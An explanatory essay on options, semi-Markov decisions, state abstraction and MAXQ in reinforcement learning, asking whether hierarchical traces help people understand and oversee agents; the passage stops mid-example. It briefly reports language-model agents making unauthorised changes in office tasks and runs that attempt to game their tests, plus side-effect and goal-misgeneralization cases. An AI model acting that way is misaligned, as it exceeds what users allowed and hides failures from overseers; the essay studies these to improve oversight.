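# Hierarchical and temporal abstraction as a way to understand what agents do

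## Agents, policies and the problem of reading long behaviour

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. The program, or agent, acts in an environment such as a game, a simulated building or a computer's command line, and receives a reward, a number that scores what happened. Training adjusts the agent to collect more reward, without anyone specifying the right action at each step.

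A trained agent may take thousands of small actions to reach one result, and a person checking its work has to make sense of them. Abstraction means describing the behaviour in larger units. Temporal abstraction treats many consecutive time steps as one action, such as "fetch the key". State abstraction groups many detailed situations into one, such as "the agent has the key and the door is still locked". In a hierarchy, a decision about a large unit governs the smaller decisions that carry it out. Engineers developed hierarchical agents mainly to improve learning and performance, and the same structure does not necessarily help people understand an agent.

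### States, rewards and policies

At each time step $t$ the agent is in a state $S_t$ and selects an action $A_t$. The environment then produces a reward $R_{t+1}$ and a new state $S_{t+1}$. The probability of each new state, $p(s' \mid s, a)$, depends only on the current state and action. A problem of this form is a Markov decision process.

A policy, written $\pi$, is the rule an agent uses to choose an action in each state. It can specify a single action or assign a probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ to each possible action, and in current agents it is usually a neural network. One run of the agent produces a trajectory, the sequence of states, actions and rewards.

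Training aims at a high return, which is the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 loses a tenth of its worth for each step of delay. The value function gives the average return an agent can expect from a state if it follows a given policy from there on:

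$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\,G_t \mid S_t = s\,\right]$$

The value of a state also equals the expected next reward plus $\gamma$ times the expected value of the next state, so an agent can compute values by working backwards from where rewards occur.

To improve its decisions without acting, an agent needs a model of the environment, which predicts the next state and reward. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), a survey of hierarchical reinforcement learning, uses "planning" for any computation with such a model that produces or improves decisions. Many successful agents don't plan in this sense. Their policies map each state directly to an action, and an observer may not be able to tell them from agents that plan.

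The same vocabulary covers agents built on language models. In *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026), the state is the task instruction plus everything the agent has done and observed so far. An action might be a block of code, and the agent receives a reward of 0 or 1 at the end, when automatic tests check the environment.

### A key, a door and an exit

DoorKey is a standard task for these agents, from the MiniGrid collection of small grid worlds. The agent must pick up a key, open a locked door and reach a goal on the other side of a wall (*Reward Shaping and Action Masking for Compositional Tasks using Behavior Trees*, 2026). In a similar task from *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026), the agent earns a reward only at the goal and nothing for the key or the door.

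A small version has 40 cells, in five rows of eight. A wall separates the fifth column from the sixth, and its only opening is a locked door in the middle row. The agent starts in the bottom left corner. The key is in the top row, third column, and the exit is in the bottom right corner. The agent can move up, down, left or right. It picks up the key by entering the key's cell, and if it walks into the door while holding the key, the door unlocks and the agent passes through. Reaching the exit earns a reward of 1 and ends the run, and everything else earns 0.

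The quickest run takes 6 steps to the key, 5 to unlock and pass the door, and 4 to the exit. A state consists of the agent's cell, whether it holds the key, and whether the door is open. The door cannot open without the key, so each cell has at most three combinations of key and door, for a total of at most 120 states.

Here is a complete log of the moves in one such run: up, up, right, up, up, right, right, down, right, down, right, right, down, right, down.

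Every entry is accurate, and anyone with the log could replay the run exactly, but they would learn very little from it about what the agent is doing. The agent picks up the key on the sixth move and unlocks the door on the eleventh, yet the entries on either side of the change are "right" in both places. The particular moves also hardly matter, because this map has 540 different shortest runs (15 routes to the key, 6 through the door and 6 to the exit), and "fetch the key, unlock the door, go to the exit" describes all of them.

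The value function is no more informative. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the starting state is worth $0.9^{14}$, or about 0.23, under a policy that takes a shortest route. The value is 0.43 with the key in hand and 0.73 just past the door, but it grows by one ninth on every move, with no jump at the key or the door.

A log that included the states would work better here, because each state has only three facts and a reader would see the key and the door change. It would help less if each state were a camera image and nobody had marked which changes matter. Runs can also be much longer. Obtaining diamonds in the video game Minecraft takes thousands of low-level actions, according to *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025). In *Transect*, work led by the UK AI Security Institute, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) examined a single run in which a language-model agent tried to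 produce a machine-learning paper. The run included 13 million generated tokens (the word fragments that such models read and write), 554 top-level tool calls and 79 sub-agents, which accounted for 89% of the tokens. A final score for such a run doesn't show abandoned strategies or attempts to game the test, and expert reading time cannot grow as fast as the transcripts.

### The claim that a hierarchy makes behaviour readable

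Klissarov and colleagues list interpretability among the benefits of hierarchical reinforcement learning. Their example is a robot finding its way through a building. The forces at its joints mean little to an observer, but a sequence like "reach the stairs", then "descend to the first floor", is easy to follow and therefore possible to correct. A hierarchy could therefore give people a readable interface to an agent's decisions, though they note that only some hierarchical algorithms produce interpretable behaviour.

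The claim is plausible, but their survey does little to establish it. Their table of method families has columns for credit assignment (working out which decisions led to a result), exploration and transfer to new tasks, but none for interpretability. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, started instead from methods meant to explain agents and found 20 relevant works on hierarchical policies. Twelve focus on interpretability, which shows interest in the idea but leaves open how well such policies help people understand agents.

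Fernandes and Sardinha (2026), in *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, tested how people respond when an agent announces its current subtask. In the cooperative cooking game Overcooked-AI, the agent's "manager" network chooses one of twelve subtasks, such as picking up an onion from the dispenser, and its "worker" network makes the individual moves. The agent could therefore announce "I'm getting an onion" instead of reporting three steps south and a button press. Thirty-eight participants played with text announcements, spoken announcements or none. The announcements had no significant effect on team performance, although players who received them showed a trend towards faster improvement. Those who heard spoken announcements reported a weaker bond with the agent.

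The study had few participants, many of them experienced gamers, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. It also measured how well the team cooked, which is at best an indirect measure of how well people understood the agent. Two details of the set-up are more informative. In a pilot, people could not follow announcements made at every time step, so the researchers had to filter them. The manager also chooses a subtask again at every step, without using a model of the world, so "I'm getting an onion" accurately reports the current subtask but does not commit the agent to it at the next step.

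### Predicting, explaining and knowing the process

Whether an abstraction helps people understand an agent depends on what "understand" means. It can mean predicting what the agent will do next, explaining why it made a particular choice, or knowing the process that produced the behaviour. An abstraction can help with one of these without helping with the others.

Prediction is the easiest to measure. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) compares tests in which people predict an agent's next action, its next subgoal (a condition to be reached on the way to the final goal) or its overall goal. Predicting the next action is simple to score but reveals little when a run has hundreds or thousands of actions. Predicting subgoals suits long runs much better, but researchers have no agreed definition of a subgoal and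 no objective way to determine which subgoal an agent actually has, so someone may have to label the answers by hand.

Overall goals don't present that difficulty, because the experimenter sets them through the reward. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, trained agents to play Ms. Pacman with four different goals, including losing a life quickly. They asked 100 people to identify the goal from an explanation of the agent's behaviour. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

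| Explanation shown | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| Forecast of rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Sentence naming the next action | 28.7% |
| Image highlighting what influenced the next action | 22.5% |

The two explanations that cover a stretch of time did best. This is only mildly encouraging for temporal abstraction, because the formats also differ in other ways, and the reward forecast led largely because people could spot the one goal with negative rewards from the sign alone. More worryingly, how well participants felt they understood an explanation did not correlate with how often they were right.

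That gap matters for explanations of a choice, because people tend to judge them by how sensible they sound. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. "It went up to get the key" is a plausible explanation of the first move in the grid, but it is faithful only if it matches the process that produced the move.

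Knowing that process is the most demanding kind of understanding. It answers the question "How does the model work?", which *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) places under transparency. Good prediction is often enough for practical purposes in familiar conditions, but different processes can produce the same behaviour while conditions stay the same and different behaviour when they change.

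*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mouse in a maze whose cheese is usually in the top left corner. "Go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" call for the same moves in most of the training mazes, so a reader cannot tell from a log of those mazes which goal the agent has learned. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) rewarded an agent only for opening chests, each of which used up a key, and trained it in mazes where keys were scarce. When they moved it to mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, though the extra keys were useless.

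Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) formalise the problem in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. They assume a competent agent that acts on an internal model of the world and correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where people observe it. In one of their examples, a medical system chooses between two treatments for a disease that blood pressure also affects. They construct two internal models that agree on everything observable so far. Once patients take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure, a system using one model would choose the first treatment, and a system using the other would choose the second. Observing the system in the original setting therefore cannot determine which treatment it will choose in the new one. In other cases the observations rule out some decisions, so behaviour gives partial information about what an agent will do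 in new settings.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. In the grid, a useful related input is one where the door is already open. The direct route to the exit then takes 11 moves, and the route via the key takes 15. An agent that fetches the key to get through the door should now take the direct route, while one that has come to pursue keys will still make the detour. Moving the key one cell to the left would not distinguish the two, so the test depends on which related inputs are chosen, and a description that passes may still be wrong about the mechanism.

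### Where the abstraction sits

How far we can trust the description "fetch the key" also depends on whether it was built into the agent, fitted to its behaviour from outside, or found inside its network.

A built-in abstraction helps select the agent's actions. The cooking agent's manager is one example. The most common formal version is the option, a skill with its own rules for starting, acting and stopping. If the manager outputs "fetch the key" and a lower-level policy acts on that output, the label helps cause the moves. It does not explain why the manager chose it, and the lower-level policy may do something other than what the label suggests.

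An analyst can instead fit an abstraction to an agent that was never designed to have one. *Graphectory Viewer* (2026) condenses the logs of software-writing agents into graphs by merging repeated actions. For one combination of agent and model, it reduced logs averaging 15,895 lines to graphs of about 15 nodes, which made it much easier to see when the agent was repeating steps without making progress. However, the three-part description of the grid fits all 540 shortest runs whether or not anything in the agent's network corresponds to a key. Pilditch and colleagues, whose software uses language models to divide a run into labelled phases, warn that agreement among those models does not make the labels correct.

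The remaining possibility is that the network has formed the abstraction by itself during training. Klissarov and colleagues note that a single network with no separate parts for skills or goals may still encode them implicitly in its parameters. Saulières distinguishes intrinsic explanations, where the policy is interpretable by design, from post-hoc ones, which are produced after training. The post-hoc category includes both fitting an abstraction from outside the network and discovering one inside it, but these require different evidence. To show that a network uses an abstraction, researchers have to read it from the network's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs, and then change those activations to see whether the behaviour changes.

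## Options: actions that last many steps

An option is a skill that an agent can choose as if it were a single action, though it may take many time steps to carry out. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) gave options their standard definition, which Klissarov and colleagues still use in their survey with only small changes.

Options are built into the agent, so a record of them describes part of the process that produced the behaviour. The definition of an option helps show which parts of that process the record leaves out.

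### The parts of an option

An option $o = \langle \mathcal{I}, \pi, \beta \rangle$ has three components:

- The initiation set $\mathcal{I}$ contains the states in which the agent may start the option.
- The option's policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ selects actions while the option is running.
- The termination function $\beta(s)$ is the probability that the option stops when the agent reaches state $s$.

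Sutton and colleagues give the example of opening a door. This option can start only where there is a door. Its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and the option ends once the door has opened. The designer needs to define the policy only for states in which the option can run. For instance, a robot's skill for docking with its battery charger needs no rule for places where the charger is out of sight.

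For the small grid with the key, the locked door and the exit, a designer could write these options:

| Option | Where it may start | How it acts | When it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the key | Left of the wall, without the key | Shortest route to the key | On picking up the key |
| Go through the door | Left of the wall, with the key in hand or the door already open | Shortest route to the door and through it | In the first cell beyond the wall |
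| Go to the exit | Right of the wall | Shortest route to the exit | At the exit |

A single move also counts as an option, one that always stops after one step, so an agent can choose among long skills and single moves in the same way. Designers can write options by hand, as here, or let the agent learn them.

In the simplest case, an option's policy and termination function depend only on the current state. Such an option cannot be set to stop after 20 steps, because the state does not record how long the option has been running. Sutton and colleagues therefore also allow options that depend on everything that has happened since they started, which makes time limits possible.

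### Running an option, and stopping it early

The high-level policy, written $\mu(o \mid s)$, chooses among the options that may start in the current state. In the bottom left corner of the grid, only "fetch the key" may start, so the high-level policy selects it, and the option's policy makes the first move. The agent still lacks the key in the new cell, so the termination function is 0 and the option's policy makes another move. On the sixth move, the agent picks up the key, so the termination function is 1 and the option stops. The high-level policy then selects "go through the door".

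Researchers call this call-and-return, because it resembles a computer program that calls a subroutine and waits for it to finish. Klissarov and colleagues describe it as the most widely used way of running options. It saves computation when high-level decisions take a lot of computing, for instance when each one involves a search through possible plans. The drawback is that the agent cannot switch to another option until the current one ends, even if the situation has changed.

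The alternative is to let the agent interrupt an option. Suppose someone else opens the door after the agent has made two moves up. Under call-and-return, the agent still has to finish fetching the key, though it no longer needs it. It takes 13 more moves in total to reach the exit, and the reward is worth $0.9^{12}$, or about 0.28. If the agent interrupts the option and goes straight to the door, it takes 9 more moves to reach the exit, and the reward is worth $0.9^{8}$, or about 0.43.

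Sutton and colleagues analyse a rule that interrupts option $o$ in state $s$ whenever continuing it is worth less than choosing again, that is, when $q_\mu(s, o) < v_\mu(s)$. They prove that, for a fixed set of options, following this rule never lowers the value of any state and raises the value of every state from which there is some chance of an interruption.

Interrupting options can save many steps. In one example, an agent crosses an open area using seven options, each of which leads to a landmark. The agent takes 600 steps if it travels from landmark to landmark, but 474 if it can interrupt its options and cut the corners. The best possible route in single moves takes 425. Interruption needs little extra computation, because planning has already produced the values that the interruption rule compares.

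An agent can reconsider its current option every $k$ steps, and with $k = 1$ it may never follow an option for more than one step. In that case, the options still help it compute values, but they no longer divide its behaviour into long stretches. Klissarov and colleagues add that if the agent is still learning its options, unrestricted interruption can shrink all of them to one step.

### Option models and semi-Markov decision processes

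To plan with options, an agent needs to predict what each one will do. An option model has two parts. The reward model is the expected discounted reward that the option collects while it runs. If the option starts in state $s$ at time $t$ and stops after $k$ steps, then

$$R(s, o) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} R_{t+k}\,\right]$$

The number of steps $k$ may vary from one occasion to the next. The transition model covers where the option ends, and it discounts each possible ending by the time taken to get there:

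$$P(s' \mid s, o) = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \gamma^k \, p(s', k \mid s, o)$$

Here $p(s', k \mid s, o)$ is the probability that the option stops in state $s'$ after exactly $k$ steps. Suppose the floor is slippery, so fetching the key takes 6 steps half the time and 8 steps otherwise. The entry for "at the key" is $0.5 \times 0.9^6 + 0.5 \times 0.9^8$, or about 0.48, even though the agent is certain to get there. The entries of a transition model therefore add up to less than 1.

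The two parts give the value of choosing an option and then continuing with the high-level policy:

$$q_\mu(s, o) = R(s, o) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, o)\, v_\mu(s')$$

This has the same form as the equation for a single move, except that $P$ already includes the discount. An agent can therefore plan with options using the same methods it uses for ordinary actions.

The justification is a theorem that Sutton and colleagues summarise as "MDP + options = SMDP". In an SMDP, or semi-Markov decision process, each choice may last a variable number of steps, but its outcome and duration must depend only on the choice and the state in which the agent makes it.

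Options meet this requirement. Once an option $o$ starts in state $s$, its policy and termination function determine the probability of each action and of stopping, and the environment's response depends only on the current state and action. The probabilities of where the option will end, how long it will take and how much reward it will collect therefore depend only on $s$ and $o$.

The theorem assumes that the set of options is fixed and that the agent runs each one to its end. If learning changes an option's policy, its old model may be wrong. Interrupting options changes when they stop, so the models for uninterrupted options no longer describe the behaviour.

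### Three decisions instead of fifteen

In the grid, every move is deterministic and the only reward is 1 for reaching the exit. Fetching the key from the starting corner takes 6 moves and gives no reward, so it contributes a factor of $0.9^6$, or about 0.531. Going through the door takes 5 moves and contributes $0.9^5$, or about 0.590.

Going to the exit takes 4 moves and earns the reward on the last of them. The reward model discounts that reward by only three steps, because a reward on an option's first move would count in full. The contribution is $0.9^3$, or 0.729, and the run ends there. The value of the starting state is

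$$v(\text{start}) = 0.9^6 \times 0.9^5 \times 0.9^3 = 0.9^{14} \approx 0.229$$

This is the same value as for the 15 single moves.

The options reduce the amount of planning needed. A simple planner starts with all values at zero and improves them in repeated sweeps over the states. With single moves, information about the exit spreads by one cell per sweep and reaches the starting corner on the fifteenth sweep. With the three options, the first sweep gives correct values to every state right of the wall, the second to states where the agent can go through the door, and the third to the remaining states.

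Sutton and colleagues demonstrate the same effect in a grid of four rooms where a third of moves go in an unintended direction. They give the agent eight options that lead from anywhere in a room to one of its doorways. When the goal is in a doorway, two sweeps produce accurate values throughout the grid, while a planner using single moves has worked out values for little more than the area around the goal.

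This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of options, because it assumes that their models already exist. Someone had to work out that fetching the key takes six moves. That work is worthwhile when the agent can reuse the result. For example, if the designer moves the exit to another cell on the right, only the model of the last option changes. Extra options can also slow planning down, because the agent has more possibilities to consider.

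Current robotics uses the same arithmetic. *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) treats a fixed sequence of $C$ robot commands as one action, adds up the discounted rewards within it, and discounts what follows by $\gamma^C$. In *Compositional Planning with Jumpy World Models*, Farebrother, Pirotta and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict the states an agent will reach under each of many ready-made policies, over short or long periods. On long simulated navigation and manipulation tasks, planning over these policies improved results by an average of 200% relative to planning with single actions. A one-step model must take its own predictions as input hundreds of times to predict that far ahead, so its errors accumulate.

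The policies in the plans that Farebrother and colleagues evaluate are harder for an observer to interpret than "fetch the key". At every step, the agent switches to the next policy with a set probability, so a switch does not mean that the agent has achieved anything in particular.

### What a trace of options tells an observer

A trace of options lists which option was running and when. In the grid run, "fetch the key" ran for moves 1 to 6, "go through the door" for moves 7 to 11, and "go to the exit" for moves 12 to 15. An observer who sees the agent move right on its third move can look up what the move was for, in the sense that the option running at the time ends when the agent has the key.

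The current state may not contain information about which option is running. Sutton and colleagues point out that an option for picking up an object and one for putting it down can require different actions in the same intermediate state. To predict the next action, an observer has to know both the state and the option.

An observer can also use the termination function and the option model to predict when an option should end and in what state. Fetching the key, for example, should end after six moves with the key in hand. If the option is still running on the tenth move, the observer knows that something has gone wrong long before the run fails. In a log of single moves, nothing would mark the tenth move as unusual.

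This check can mislead unless the trace records the state in which each option stopped, because an option may stop after either success or failure. The docking skill in Sutton and colleagues' paper, for example, stops when the robot has docked and also when the robot strays outside the area where the skill works. To judge reliability, an observer also needs separate probabilities and durations, because the transition model combines them. With a discount factor of 0.9, an entry of 0.53 could describe an option that always succeeds after six steps, or one that succeeds after a single step 59% of the time and otherwise ends elsewhere.

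The trace omits how the agent carried out each option and what else changed on the way. Suppose a vase stands between the key and the door, in the second row and fourth column, and an agent breaks it by walking over it. One agent goes right, right, down, down, right and misses the vase, while another goes right, down, right, down, right and breaks it. Both take five moves and earn the same return, and their option traces are identical, including the timing.

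The vase example comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which describes a robot that is rewarded only for moving a box across a room. The robot will probably knock over a vase in its path, because a reward for one aspect of the environment leaves the agent indifferent to the others. In a grid world from *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019), an agent that followed only the specified reward walked over a vase on its way to the goal, while two agents with penalties for side effects went round it.

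The definition of an option does not prevent this. If the designer trains "go through the door" only to reach the far side quickly, the option's policy takes no account of the vase, and the trace is too abstract to show this. The end state would reveal the damage only if someone had thought to include the vase's condition in it. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides from McGill University, Luo suggests that abstract descriptions are sometimes easier to understand because the system is smaller, but warns, "Mind over-abstraction!"

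Language-model agents cause similar damage in office work. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal, the agent also made a change the user had not authorised. Many of these cases came from ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked first. The figure for unambiguous tasks was 4.1%, which is a fairer measure of the damage agents do while pursuing a clear goal.

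In one type of task, the user asks the agent to reply to a customer's email about an outage, and the agent might also comment on a linked internal ticket. These agents do not use formal options, but "replied to the customer" would be an accurate summary whether or not the agent added the comment. The benchmark detects the extra comment by comparing every change the agent makes with a list of authorised changes. The same check could accompany a trace of options, although it depends on a good list.

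### What a fixed set of options costs

Single moves can produce any behaviour that options can, so adding options never raises the best return an agent could achieve. Restricting the agent to a fixed set of options can lower that return. In the four rooms, an agent with only the doorway options can reach a goal in the middle of a room only by chance, while walking between doorways. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a ready-made skill for opening doors, which may fail on a stuck door that needs an unusual push and jiggle.

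If the option models are correct, an agent that follows such a plan will on average obtain the plan's predicted return, even when a better plan exists outside the set. Sutton and colleagues note that planning over groups of states generally does not guarantee this.

A missing option can also mislead an observer. Suppose the designer had allowed "go through the door" to start only with the key in hand. The agent would then fetch the key even when the door is already open. If the agent could go through without the key, this detour would suggest that it was pursuing keys, but here it shows only that the agent has no option for walking through an open door without one. To infer an agent's goals, an observer therefore needs to know which options it could have chosen.

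Commitment is the other drawback, and recent evidence about it comes mainly from robots. Many robot policies produce a short sequence of actions, called a chunk, and carry out several of them before using new camera images. This commits the robot more strictly than an option would, because an option's policy responds to every new state and only the choice of option stays fixed.

*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) investigated why long chunks of actions often improve performance even though they delay reactions. It found that chunks mainly compensate for a policy's short memory. Human demonstrators act partly on what they remember, and a policy that sees only the last frame or two cannot reproduce this behavior if it chooses one action at a time. When policies had a long enough history, those that reconsidered most often performed best.

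However, a change during a movement does not always do more harm than one present from the start. *CALVIN-MAX* (Pakdamansavoji, 2026) tested ten robot policies on simulated tasks in three versions: no change, a change in place when an instruction began, and the same change arriving while the robot was moving. Changes during movement lowered every policy's success on the instruction by 4.4 to 9.9 percentage points compared with no change.

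The effect of timing depended on the kind of change. Changes to what the robot saw, such as a shifted camera, reduced performance by 5.4 points less when they happened mid-movement. For changes to the scene or the robot itself, such as a moved target, timing made no detectable difference. This comparison combines the harm from commitment with the benefit of progress already made, so it does not show that commitment is harmless. When Pakdamansavoji returned the robots to their positions at the start of the instruction, the benefit disappeared.

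The best time to reconsider probably depends on what the agent is doing. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026) suggests that a robot can commit for longer when it is moving predictably through free space, and should check sooner when it is touching things, is uncertain or is about to take an irreversible action. Walking towards a vase would be a reason to check sooner, provided that the agent's state includes the vase.

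More frequent checks also make the trace less useful for prediction. Under call-and-return, an observer who sees "fetch the key" knows what the agent will be doing until the option ends. If the agent can interrupt, the observer can rely on that label only until the next check, and predicting further requires knowing what would make the agent switch. The cooking agent is the extreme case because it chose its subtask again at every step.

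## Grouping states and dividing tasks

Options group time steps, and a description of behaviour can similarly group states. "The agent still needs the key" covers every cell where the agent might be standing while it looks for the key. Researchers developed such groupings to make planning and learning more efficient, and they have worked out when an agent can choose actions using groups instead of individual states without losing reward. These guarantees cover only reward, but a person overseeing the agent may care about other things.

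### From detailed states to abstract ones

*A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, 2020) defines a state abstraction as a function $\phi: S \to S_\phi$ that maps each detailed state to one abstract state. One of Abel's examples is a wide hallway with an exit at the far end. The agent's sideways position doesn't affect the best action, so all cells at the same distance along the hallway can form one abstract state.

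To plan with abstract states, an agent needs to know how likely each action is to take it from one group to another. The states within a group may differ on this, so the usual method averages over them:

$$T_\phi(g' \mid g, a) = \sum_{s \in g} w(s) \sum_{s' \in g'} p(s' \mid s, a)$$

Here $g$ and $g'$ are groups, and $w(s)$ is the weight of state $s$ in the average. The weights within each group add up to 1.

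The grid with the key, the door and the exit has 160 combinations of position, key and door, including 40 in which the door is open although the agent has no key. Three stages cover them all:

| Stage | Combinations | Best option |
|---|---|---|
| Left of the wall, no key, door locked | 25 | Fetch the key |
| Left of the wall, with the key or an open door | 75 | Go through the door |
| Right of the wall | 60 | Go to the exit |

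The stages are enough to choose the next option, because the same option is best throughout each stage, but they are not enough to choose a single move. While the agent needs the key, it can be in any of 24 cells, and moving up gets the key from only one of them. If the cells are weighted equally, the averaged model gives every upward move a 1 in 24 chance of getting the key. In this model, an agent that kept moving up would get the key after 24 moves on average. In the actual grid, an agent that did so from the starting corner would walk to the top left corner and stay there.

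The model is inaccurate because it uses only the current group, while the agent's earlier moves also carry information about where it is. In *Projection Abstractions in Planning Under the Lenses of Abstractions for MDPs*, Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2024) therefore describe the process over groups as partially observable, and warn that treating it as an ordinary Markov decision process may give poor results.

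The stages also don't show how long an option will take. Fetching the key takes six moves from the starting corner but only one from the cell next to the key. In an undisturbed run, each of the other two options always starts from the same cell, so its length does not vary. But an observer who knows only the current stage, and not when it began, can predict which option comes next but not when it will start.

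One framework that Canonaco and colleagues compare keeps the lowest and highest values in a group instead of an average. For the time needed to fetch the key, this would give "between one and six moves", which is vague but true in every cell.

### Which groupings are safe for the agent

Whether an agent can rely on a grouping depends on what the states in a group have in common. In *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, Walsh, Li and Littman review five criteria they set out in 2006. Most of them involve the value of an action, $Q(s,a)$, the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following a given policy. Q-learning is a standard method for estimating action values from experience. The table lists the criteria from strictest to loosest.

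| What states in a group must share | Planning with the groups | Q-learning with the groups |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and transitions | Optimal | Optimal |
| Action values under every policy | Optimal | Optimal |
| Action values under the best policy | Optimal | Optimal |
| The best action and its value | Optimal | Optimal policy, but the values may never settle |
| The best action only | Can fail | Can fail |

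The strictest criterion is also called bisimulation. Two states may share a group only if every action earns the same reward in both and has the same probability of leading to each group:

$$R(s_1,a) = R(s_2,a), \qquad \sum_{s' \in g} p(s' \mid s_1,a) = \sum_{s' \in g} p(s' \mid s_2,a)$$

Grouping states that share the same best action can still lead to poor plans. Suppose two corridors lead from a junction to chests, with a reward of 1 in the left chest and 10 in the right. Opening the chest is the best action at the end of either corridor, so a grouping that preserves only the best action can put the two ends together. A planner then treats both corridors as leading to the same place, with an average reward of 5.5, and takes the shorter one even if it leads to the smaller reward. Requiring the best action to have the same value in every grouped state would keep the two ends separate.

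Walsh and colleagues illustrate how much information each criterion discards with a grid world whose states have two coordinates, a colour and a counter. One action changes the colour, with a penalty that depends on the current colour, and is never the best choice. A grouping that preserves all optimal action values drops only the counter. One that preserves only the best action and its value also drops the colour. This doesn't harm the agent, but the grouped states no longer show how bad it would have been to change the colour. The loosest criterion keeps a single coordinate, and planning with it produces a worse policy.

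The three stages in the grid meet only the loosest criterion, applied to options instead of actions. Within the stage where the agent needs the key, the value of fetching it ranges from 0.23 in the starting corner to 0.39 next to the key. This variation is harmless here because, unlike at the junction, the agent never has to choose between two places in the same stage.

A stricter grouping would be much harder to read. Any criterion that preserves the value of the best action must separate cells at different distances from the exit, so it would split "needs the key" into at least six groups. Han and Tschiatschek had this problem in *Option Transfer and SMDP Abstraction with Successor Features*, in a world of rooms containing keys, doors and stars. When they grouped states by their approximate optimal action values for finding a key, the groups did not match phases of the task and were no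 use for finding a star. They then grouped states in which the same options lead to similar results, and the abstract model followed the sequence of finding keys, opening doors and finding the star.

### Grouping states that are only similar

In many environments no two states are exactly alike, so the strict criteria merge nothing. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, calculated how much an agent can lose by grouping states that are merely similar. Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the optimal values of each action differ by at most $\varepsilon$ within a group. If $V^*$ is the best possible value and $V^\phi$ is the value of the policy that the agent finds by planning with the groups, then in every state

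$$V^*(s) - V^\phi(s) \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, the right-hand side is $200\varepsilon$. No policy can have a value above 10 under these assumptions, so the bound gives no information once $\varepsilon$ reaches 0.05. Values in the first stage of the grid differ by about 0.16. The bound is therefore uninformative for the three stages, even though an agent that uses them to choose options loses no reward.

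In Abel and colleagues' experiments, actual losses depended heavily on the task. In a taxi problem where the agent earns reward by delivering passengers, grouping did not reduce performance up to an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.025, but beyond that performance collapsed. The researchers' explanation is that once grouping merges states the agent must tell apart to reach the goal, the agent cannot reach it and earns nothing. In a randomly generated problem with many near-optimal policies, performance declined smoothly.

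They also had to solve each problem before they could group its states. This defeats the purpose if the aim is to save computation, but it matters less if the aim is to summarise a trained policy.

Even good groupings may not help an agent learn. Abel, Arumugam and colleagues found in *Toward Good Abstractions for Lifelong Learning* that grouping states sped up learning consistently only in a very simple grid. It brought no improvement in a grid of four rooms. They suggest this is because the agent spends most of its time inside a single group, so it still has to explore the group step by step, and any reward it receives gets spread over many states. Agents learned fastest when they also had options that carried them from one group to another.

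### MAXQ and the taxi

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000) combines state and temporal abstraction by dividing a task into a tree of subtasks, each of which can ignore different parts of the state. The designer specifies when each subtask ends and which actions or smaller subtasks it may use. The agent learns how to carry out each subtask.

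The standard example is a taxi in a grid of 25 squares with four marked locations: Red, Green, Blue and Yellow. A passenger waits at one of them and wants to go to one of them. Each action costs 1, an illegal pickup or putdown brings a penalty of 10, and delivering the passenger earns 20. There is no discounting. The passenger can be at any of the four locations or in the taxi, so there are $25 \times 5 \times 4 = 500$ states. The task tree has four subtasks:

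- Root, the whole task, can use Get and Put.
- Get can use Navigate and the pickup action.
- Put can use Navigate and the putdown action.
- Navigate, which has one of the four locations as its target, can use moves north, south, east and west.

MAXQ splits the value of every choice in two:

$$Q(i, s, a) = V(a, s) + C(i, s, a)$$

Here $i$ is the current task and $a$ is the action or subtask the agent might choose. $V(a,s)$ is the expected reward from carrying out $a$. The completion value, $C(i,s,a)$, is the expected reward from finishing task $i$ after $a$ is done. If $a$ is itself a subtask, its value splits in the same way, and so on down to single actions.

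Suppose the passenger is waiting at Red, one move north of the taxi, and wants to go to Blue. The best plan takes one move to Red, one pickup, seven moves to Blue and one putdown. These ten actions cost 10 and the delivery earns 20, so the state has a value of 10. MAXQ arrives at the same figure in steps:

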